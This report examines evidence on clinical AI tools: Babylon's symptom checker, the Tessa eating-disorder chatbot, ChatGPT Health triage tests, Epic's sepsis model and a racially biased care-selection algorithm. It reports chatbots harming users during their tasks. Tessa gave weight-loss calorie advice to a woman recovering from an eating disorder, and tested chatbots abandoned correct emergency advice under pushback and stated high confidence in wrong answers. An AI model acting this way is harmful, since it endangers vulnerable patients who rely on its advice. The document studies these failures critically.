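### The sale of Watson Health

Watson Health was much larger than its cancer adviser. IBM had paid $2.6 billion in 2016 for Truven, which had access to 100 million patient records, and it also sold tools for genomics, clinical trials and medical imaging. By the time of STAT's 2018 story, IBM had laid off staff from Truven and two other companies it had bought, Phytel and Explorys. Becker's Hospital Review reported that some of the laid-off staff blamed poor internal organisation and IBM's failure to make Watson profitable. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's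 data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which turned them into a company called Merative.

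## Company claims against regulators' and clinicians' records: Babylon Health and the Tessa chatbot

Watson for Oncology's advice reached patients only through a doctor. Babylon Health's symptom checker and Tessa, a chatbot about eating disorders, advised the public directly, so only the person asking for help could reject a bad answer. Outsiders exposed the faults of both by typing in questions and publishing the replies.

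### How Babylon's symptom checker chose its advice

The entrepreneur Ali Parsa founded Babylon in 2013, according to IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, and the company offered remote appointments and an automated symptom checker. New Statesman's *Could an app replace your GP* (2018) reported that by 2018 Babylon claimed 1.4 million UK users, including the health secretary, and that the National Health Service had tried the app.

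The symptom checker performed triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where to get it. Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), most of them Babylon employees, explain how it worked in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*. Medical experts drew a network linking diseases to risk factors and symptoms. The frequency of each disease came from population statistics where available, and several doctors independently estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. From a user's answers, the system calculated the probability of each disease and chose the next question that would best help confirm or rule out the likely ones.

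It then considered six possible recommendations, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. For each, it combined the probability of every disease with the harm that disease would do if the patient followed the recommendation. It added a penalty for excessive caution, then chose the recommendation with the lowest expected harm. Fixed rules overrode this calculation when a user reported certain dangerous combinations of symptoms, known as red flags.

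An invented example shows how sensitive such a calculation can be to the estimated probabilities. Suppose chest pain has only two possible causes, a heart attack or indigestion, and the patient can stay at home or go to hospital. Staying at home with a heart attack counts as 100 points of harm, and going to hospital with indigestion as 2. If the probability of a heart attack is 5%, the expected harm is 5 points for staying at home and 1.9 for going to hospital, so the system recommends hospital. If the model puts the probability at 1%, the expected harm is 1 point for staying at home and 1.98 for going to hospital, so it recommends staying at home. Indigestion is the more likely cause in both cases, so the advice depends on the model's calibration as well as on ranking the causes correctly. Bad advice could also come from a poorly chosen harm score or a missing red-flag rule, and the user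 could not tell which was the cause.

### The 2018 comparison with doctors

Babylon had earlier claimed that its advice was safe "100 per cent of the time", according to New Statesman. In June 2018 it published a comparison of a newer system with doctors. Independent practitioners wrote 100 fictional cases. General practitioners (GPs), some of them Babylon employees, played the patients, and the chatbot and seven other GPs each questioned them. The chatbot handled all 100 cases, and each doctor saw between 47 and 78.

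A senior doctor who did not know which answers came from the chatbot set the least and most urgent acceptable advice for each case. Razzaki and colleagues called advice "safe" if it was at least as urgent as the minimum, and "appropriate" if it fell within the range. The chatbot's advice was safe in 97.0% of cases and appropriate in 90.0%, compared with averages of 93.1% and 90.5% for the doctors. Its advice was not urgent enough in three cases and too urgent in seven. A sample of 100 cases is too small to prove that the chatbot was safer, because the 95% confidence interval for its rate of unsafe advice runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes the doctors' average of 6.9%.

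The chatbot's diagnoses were harder to score. Its list of possible conditions included the right one in 80.0% of cases, compared with 83.9% for the doctors. The senior doctor rated the overall quality of 83% of the chatbot's lists as at least "okay". One of Babylon's own GPs, rating the same lists, gave that rating to only 52% of them, but to 84% of the doctors' lists.

The claim about exam questions rested on a separate, smaller test. The team took questions from preparation material for the exam that British doctors must pass to become GPs. The chatbot's top three suggestions included the right condition in 13 of 15 questions (86.7%) from one part of the exam and 27 of 36 (75.0%) from another. Both rates exceeded 72%, the average pass mark for the whole exam in recent years, but two more misses in the larger set would have put its rate below that mark. The questions covered only diagnosis,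 and including the right condition among three suggestions is easier than giving it as the only answer. The team acknowledged in the paper that the result does not show an ability to pass the full exam.

The main test also differed from ordinary use. Every case involved a condition the system already covered, which ruled out children, pregnancy and skin disease. The team chose GPs to play the patients because they would interpret the case notes accurately, but this made the test less realistic, since a frightened person at home may leave out an important symptom or describe it in words the software does not recognise.

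*Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018), a two-page critique in The Lancet, found no convincing evidence that Babylon's system would outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and suggested that it might do worse. Babylon conceded part of this in its own paper, which called for larger studies of real patients. The paper also noted that the version tested had not yet been released, so people who used the app that month after hearing that it matched doctors were using different software from the version tested. Wong later told Undark, in *Medical Advice From a Bot*, that developers can change this kind of technology very quickly, which means published evidence can easily no longer match the product.

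### Chest pain and the regulator

David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, had been testing the chatbot since 2017 and posting videos of the results on Twitter under the name DrMurphy11. MedCity News reported that in one example, the app suggested gastritis (inflammation of the stomach) or a sickle cell crisis for a fictitious 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain. When Watkins demonstrated a similar case on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in February 2020, the chatbot told the patient to see a GP within six hours. A cardiologist on the programme confirmed that a heart attack was much more likely, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*.

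Journalists had found a similar fault two years earlier. Medical Brief summarised a Financial Times test in which an obese 66-year-old smoker had sudden chest pain and heavy sweating. Babylon's app suggested that nine in ten people with such symptoms were probably having a panic attack.

Babylon responded to *Newsnight* with a statement of more than 700 words, calling Watkins a troll and accusing him of more than 6,000 "misleading attacks". Watkins told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that he had simply entered red-flag symptoms and common complaints. He had first alerted the company three years earlier, according to Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020).

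The company also said that only 100 of Watkins's 2,400 tests had raised any concern. That is about 4%, but it is not the chatbot's error rate, because Watkins chose his cases to look for faults and may have repeated a failed one to see whether Babylon had fixed it. His videos show how the chatbot answered a given set of symptoms on a given date. One unsafe answer is enough to disprove a claim of perfect safety, but even thousands of these videos could not show how often real users received bad advice. Measuring that would require following a representative sample of users and finding out what was wrong with them.

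Watkins took his evidence to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medical devices in the UK. In 2018, Babylon said the agency had confirmed that the company was not under formal investigation. After Watkins met the agency in October 2020, two of its senior figures wrote to him acknowledging "concerns" about the symptom checker, and the agency was exploring how to address them, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’*. Lintern (2021) reported the letter in The Independent in March of that year. By then, Babylon was saying that people had used the tool millions of times.

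The letter is stronger evidence than a company's description of its critic because the agency had no product to defend. However, it does not measure how often the chatbot failed, and it came more than three years after the first warnings. In a 2020 BMJ article, Iacobucci found that four regulators shared responsibility for AI in British healthcare and that accountability was still lacking.

### Babylon's listing and collapse

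Babylon raised money despite the published concerns. In October 2021 it joined the New York Stock Exchange by merging with a listed shell company, at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. It collapsed in August 2023. Its American business closed, and eMed bought the British business out of administration.

By then most of Babylon's revenue came from American contracts under which insurers paid it a fixed amount for each member and Babylon covered the cost of the member's care. A company can lose heavily on such contracts if members need more treatment than it expected, however accurate its chatbot is. Neither Babylon's collapse nor its earlier valuation therefore shows whether Watkins was right. The chatbot did have some connection to the company's finances, because marketing that promised automated medicine helped to attract investors.

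### Tessa: a trial of one chatbot and the withdrawal of another

Tessa had better clinical evidence than Babylon. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist, designed its content as an interactive programme to prevent eating disorders. In 2021, she and her colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned about 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. The chatbot reduced concerns about weight and body shape and possibly prevented some eating disorders, according to a WIRED article archived in the AI Incident Database. The version in the trial followed a script, so clinicians could read all its possible responses before patients used it.

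The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) began offering Tessa free in February 2022, using software run by a company called Cass. In March 2023 NEDA announced that it would close its telephone helpline, which a small paid staff and many volunteers had run for two decades, according to the Houston Herald. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told WIRED that Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline. The trial could not have supported using it as one, because it had compared the chatbot with a waiting list, not a trained volunteer. But people who had relied on the helpline were losing it while NEDA promoted the chatbot as a "meaningful prevention resource" (Michigan Public, 2023).

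Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, tried Tessa that spring. She asked whether she could lose weight safely without triggering her disorder. Tessa said she could and recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*. A doctor might reasonably give this advice to some overweight patients, but counting calories can bring the illness back in somebody recovering from an eating disorder. Tessa gave the standard advice even though Maxwell had mentioned her disorder in the question. A helpline volunteer would very probably have recognised the danger.

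*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA at first dismissed her account, then deleted its statement when evidence supported her. NEDA withdrew Tessa and promised an investigation.

Press reports disagreed about what kind of software had produced the advice. Some described Tessa as a scripted programme that, unlike ChatGPT, did not use generative AI, which composes new text. But Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, described an AI component that generated answers, which was added after Tessa's launch, according to one report in the AI Incident Database. Thompson said NEDA did not know about the change and thought the original closed system was still running. Rauws's and Thompson's accounts therefore conflict more over what NEDA knew than over whether the software changed.

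Rauws said the component drew only on authoritative sources, attached disclaimers and performed well in most cases, but none of this was evidence from a trial. If Tessa could compose its own answers, the 2021 results no longer applied to it, because the women in the trial had received only the scripted text. NEDA continued to describe Tessa as a "closed product", and Thompson told VentureBeat that the association had seen nothing similar among 5,289 users, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. If somebody had read all 5,289 conversations, found no harmful advice and known that every user had the new version, the rate of such advice would probably be below about one in 1,800. NEDA did not indicate that any of these conditions held.

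Thompson also said Cass had reported unusual activity that looked like an attack by malicious users or bots. That might explain strange traffic, but Maxwell asked ordinary questions that a person with an eating disorder might ask. The important missing safeguard was a rule barring the vendor from changing how Tessa produced answers without NEDA's agreement and a new clinical test.

### Testing ChatGPT Health

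General-purpose chatbots now do much of what symptom checkers did. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. In January 2026 OpenAI added a health feature, ChatGPT Health, to its chatbot.

Doctors at Mount Sinai in New York tested it within days. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated a misleading opinion, such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious. In each of the 960 replies, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from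 monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

In emergencies, 33 of the chatbot's 64 replies (51.6%) told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care. It also recommended a doctor's appointment in 83 of 128 replies about patients who could safely have stayed at home. It did much better on cases of intermediate urgency, and in an additional test it recognised stroke, meningitis and two other classic emergencies every time.

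The 51.6% figure is based on 64 replies about only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma reply, the chatbot correctly described a rise in carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then played it down.

Another result from the same study may be more worrying. A 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed its suicide-prevention banner in all 16 replies when he gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. Normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a crisis line, whereas doctors may disagree about how urgent an asthma attack is.

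OpenAI replied that it had designed the product for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context, not to receive a single response, and that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*.

Independent evidence supports the first part of the objection. Enrico Coiera, who had co-written the Lancet critique of Babylon, joined a team that repeated the test on other models. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six of them the same four emergency cases. With the original instructions, which told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask clarifying questions, the models rated the emergencies too low in 17% of replies. When the team rewrote the cases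 in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter, it fell to 21%.

Much of the difference came from converting free-text replies into scores. Every free-text reply that counted as an error told the patient to be seen the same day, and many also said, for example, to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone test was high. The doctor who reviewed a sample also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed the emergency department.

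This makes 51.6% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health endangers people with emergencies. It does not show that the product is safe, because the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself or examine the suicide banner.

### Other tests of chatbots' triage advice

Tests of other products found lower rates, though each test used its own cases and definition of urgent. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots with questions about breathing problems. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* evaluated a dedicated symptom assistant, the Personal Health Assistant.

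| Tool | Urgent cases in the test | Replies that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 64 replies on asthma and ketoacidosis | 33 (51.6%) |
| Six other models, same instructions | 48 replies on the same conditions | 8 (16.7%) |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 high-risk replies on breathing problems | 4 (8%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 high-risk replies on breathing problems | 8 (16%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 50 high-risk replies on breathing problems | 11 (22%) |
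| Personal Health Assistant | 406 simulated urgent cases | 28 (6.9%) |

The Personal Health Assistant test was the largest and had the clearest standard. Its investigators decided in advance that the product would pass only if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 5%. The upper end was 9.8%, so the product failed.

Reviews of tools already in use are more reassuring, but their evidence is limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that 2% to 17.2% of assessments were not urgent enough, and that no study reported a serious injury caused by the AI. One of those studies examined only 126 assessments, too few to detect rare serious injuries.

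Patients can hardly guard against these errors by using a chatbot's stated confidence to calibrate their trust in it. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

All of these figures come from chatbots answering cases that researchers wrote or simulated, or from tools used by clinics. Measuring what happens when members of the public describe their own symptoms requires separate experiments. *SIM-UT* (2026) comes closer to this by using simulated users who continue the conversation. It examined a hearing-support chatbot in South Africa, a diabetes coach in Kenya and a service in India that checks eligibility for a respiratory programme. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then backed down as the conversation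 went on. A test with one question and one answer cannot detect this fault, which would have raised user satisfaction scores. The developers corrected the faults before releasing the revised safety features or, where a service was already running, before expanding it.

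## Independent tests on patient records: sepsis, care management and COVID-19

Critics of Babylon and ChatGPT Health had to test them on invented patients. Software inside a hospital's record system leaves better evidence, because the system stores each score alongside what later happened to the patient, and researchers can compare them years afterwards. By the time such comparisons showed how poorly the Epic Sepsis Model performed, hundreds of American hospitals were already using it. Comparisons of this kind also uncovered a racial bias in software that selected patients for extra care. Most COVID-19 models failed at an earlier stage, when reviewers read the papers describing them.

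### How the Epic Sepsis Model works

Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, explains in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that it can be very hard to tell which patients arriving with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which might need intensive care.

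Research groups had built many models to predict sepsis, but hospitals adopted few, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Vendors of patient-record software met the need by adding sepsis warnings to systems that clinicians already used all day. Epic Systems, which supplies more than half of American hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018 after developing it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

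The original model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during fitting, which makes the model less likely to pick up quirks of the training data. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Accounts differ on whether the software recalculates the score every 15 or every 20 minutes.

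In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a researcher there, describes the score as the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

An alert prompts a doctor or nurse to reassess the patient and consider treating for sepsis, which may mean ordering blood cultures, a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen), antibiotics or intravenous fluids. Even if the score were a perfectly calibrated probability, a patient who had just reached 6 would have only a 6% chance of developing sepsis within six hours, so most such alerts would be false. A hospital may accept this because an unnecessary examination does much less harm than missing sepsis,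 but only if patients above the threshold are much more likely to develop sepsis than those below it.

### The Michigan test of 2021

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. None of Epic's training data came from Michigan, so this was an external validation. The team left out stays in which staff could have received the model's alerts, so the results describe the alerts it would have sent at a threshold of 6.

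Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospital stays, or about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Readers can calculate the model's other performance measures from the published counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 6,971 stays altogether, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they answered only the first alert in each stay.

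Patients without an alert were only slightly less likely to develop sepsis than patients overall (5.4% compared with 6.6%), so a nurse would have had little reason to feel reassured when no alert appeared.

Many of the 843 flagged cases did not need an alert, because doctors were already treating them. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics promptly. By that count, staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

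The 183 patients are 7% of all those with sepsis, but some press coverage misread this result. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, wrote that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. The 183 must be a larger share of the patients who did not get timely antibiotics, since that share would be almost 10% even if none of the 1,709 unflagged patients had received them in time.

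### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes. The company argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one to reduce false alarms. Each hospital has to tune the threshold before using the model.

The objection is fair about the number of alerts, but a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. At a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the two thirds it missed at 6. The AUC would have been the same, because it does not depend on the threshold.

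Epic also pointed out that, in real use, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. If each check took five minutes, 38 checks would take a little over three hours, which many hospitals would gladly spend to treat one case of sepsis sooner. But this assumes that staff examine the 38th patient as carefully as the first, after dozens of false alerts.

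Wong and colleagues were also concerned that outsiders could not inspect the proprietary model. Epic answered that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and inputs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. But even with the full formula, a hospital has to compare the scores with outcomes to learn how well the model ranks its own patients. An editorial published with the study called for external validation of such models before hospitals adopt them widely.

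### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two objections to Epic's definition from Singh, who co-wrote the study. Epic identified patients with sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign in different ways. It also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

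In a hypothetical case, a patient's blood pressure falls and her kidneys begin to fail at noon. The model's score first crosses the alert threshold at three, and her doctor recognises sepsis and orders antibiotics at four. The alert came an hour early if sepsis began when the doctor acted, but three hours late if it began when her organs started to fail. If nobody had diagnosed her sepsis, she would have had no billing code for it. Epic's definition would then have classed her as free of sepsis, and the model's failure to flag her would not have counted as an error.

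Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, but he said its definition was not the one that matters to patients or hospitals. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) likewise cites Epic's model as an example of how evaluation choices can inflate a developer's figures.

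A later result supports this explanation. Cull and colleagues (2023) tested the original model against diagnosis codes and obtained an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

The Michigan definition also depends partly on what doctors do. A patient counted as having sepsis if she met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which require a culture and antibiotics as well as organ dysfunction, or if she had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. A patient whom nobody treated or diagnosed would not be counted under this definition either. Both definitions are proxy labels, though Michigan's is closer to the illness because it requires organ dysfunction.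 If doctors and the model tend to miss the same patients, the true sensitivity is below 33%.

### Differences between hospitals

Michigan Medicine treats unusually sick patients, which may have made the model's task harder. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill. For example, a fast pulse and an abnormal blood count stand out in a healthy 30-year-old but may be routine in someone receiving chemotherapy.

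They concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. But sepsis is also less common at these hospitals, which makes it hard to achieve a high positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct). For example, if a tool catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, about 31% of its alerts are correct when 7% of patients develop sepsis, but only about 11% are correct when 2% do.

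The mix of patients can also change quickly within one hospital. Across 24 American hospitals, the total number of sepsis alerts rose by 43% when the COVID-19 pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery. The proportion of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 21%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the patients who stayed away were healthier than average and COVID-19 can cause sepsis. The researchers considered the total number of alerts a better measure of the burden on staff.

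### Did the model read the doctors' suspicions?

A sepsis alert is useful only if it arrives before the doctor has recognised the sepsis. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the original model in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 visits, and 31% of the patients with an alert had sepsis at some point. The median warning time was zero minutes. When the team counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, the positive predictive value fell to 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%.

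Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined the timing more closely in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They measured the model's performance three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They first used every score up to discharge, then excluded scores from after the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Finally, they also excluded scores from after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

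| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient. These early scores matter most because, in 84.8% of sepsis stays, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

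Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on the team, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own belief that a patient has sepsis. The original model used antibiotics as a predictor, so when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the patient's score rises. If the patient later meets the criteria for sepsis, the high score looks like a successful prediction even though the doctor suspected it first. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

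Copying the doctors may not explain the whole drop in AUC. Patients who have just arrived have fewer test results and may not yet be very ill, so they are harder for any model to assess. The method may also lower the AUC. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, which left time for only a few scores. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and those who never had a relevant order could reach a high score at any point in their stay. The AUC of 0.47 is therefore good evidence that the model gave little early warning, but weak evidence that it ranked patients worse than chance.

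Leakage makes human calibration harder. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a patient has sepsis, orders antibiotics to be safe and then sees the score jump. She may take the jump as independent confirmation of her suspicion, even though it partly reflects her own order. To discount it properly, she would need to know which inputs had changed the score.

### Tests of the revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. It replaces the single weighted sum with many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In a 2025 test in one emergency department, its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original. Three multi-hospital studies followed in 2026.

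*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed patients at four health systems as the new version went into use. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently across the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern United States, so clinicians did not see its scores or alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) also tested it silently, at three hospitals around Boston, but without local training. All three studies used versions of the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines signs of organ dysfunction with evidence that doctors suspected an infection. The table gives one result per visit or stay.

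| Study | Visits or stays | Locally trained | AUC | Positive predictive value at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

In the four-system study, the new version did better than the original at every site. The original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. The median alert for a correctly flagged patient came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs, depending on the site.

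Dutta and colleagues likewise reported no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the original did, but perhaps still depends on them to some extent.

Even with the better figures, most alerts are false. The figures also depend on which patients are included. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. With a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 70%, the model warned of only about 42% of all cases.

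Patients who are easy to classify raise the AUC, much as easy cases raised Watson's concordance. About two thirds of the visits in the Mass General Brigham study were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the AUC was also 0.75 among patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases.

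The choice of sepsis definition also matters. For the same patients and scores, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.94 under the definition that the US government uses for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. At a threshold of 9, which flagged about a fifth of all visits, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 5.9% under the CDC's definition.

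Tuttle and colleagues raised a more basic objection to these tests. Most validations reduce a patient's stay to one number, the highest score before sepsis or discharge. If a patient has several false alerts on Monday and a correct one shortly before she develops sepsis on Wednesday, her stay counts as a single success, even though a nurse also had to respond to the false alerts. Their own version of this test used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and from the whole stay for everyone else. They point out that an AUC that mixes these two periods does not match any decision a clinician makes.

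They therefore repeated the test hour by hour, checking whether each patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for every true one. The other two studies also evaluated individual scores but reported higher AUCs, of 0.75 to 0.86 for horizons of 12 hours or less. Local training may explain part of the difference. The method may also explain part of it, because ranking patients who have been in hospital for the same time is harder than ranking a new arrival against a patient who has been stable for a week.

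Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff, but note it cannot make alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think an early false alarm often silences the later, correct one. A hospital may therefore have to choose between tiring its staff with alerts and suppressing the ones that matter most.

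Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

The sepsis studies differ in how they label an illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but they trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost rather than illness.

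Cost is a convenient but imperfect proxy for medical need. Insurance records already contain the figures, and sick people generally need more treatment, but the care they receive also depends on whether they can get to a clinic, afford to take time off and trust the doctors there. Suppose two patients have the same diabetes and heart disease. One attends every appointment and costs $10,000 a year, while the other misses half of them because she cannot leave work and costs $6,000. Software that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need of help.

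The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The software did not use race as an input, but it learned the difference in spending from the other data. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

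The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until both groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary validation would have missed the bias. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the model was well calibrated for cost, which it was built to predict. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with the patients' health, measured from diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results.

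This case also provides unusually direct evidence about whether human review corrects an algorithm's bias. The software put forward the patients with the highest scores but did not enrol anyone by itself, and primary care doctors also considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' decisions corrected a small part of the bias, much less than changing the label would have. A doctor looking at one patient has no obvious way to see that the software scores similar patients too low.

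Replacing the label worked better. The researchers helped the manufacturer test a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Human oversight was therefore important in this case at the design stage, when somebody chose what to predict.

### COVID-19 models

In early 2020, research groups rushed to build models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients would die. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* and kept updating the review as more appeared. The third update covered 232 models. The reviewers judged almost all to have a high or unclear risk of bias, and picked out only two as promising enough for further testing.

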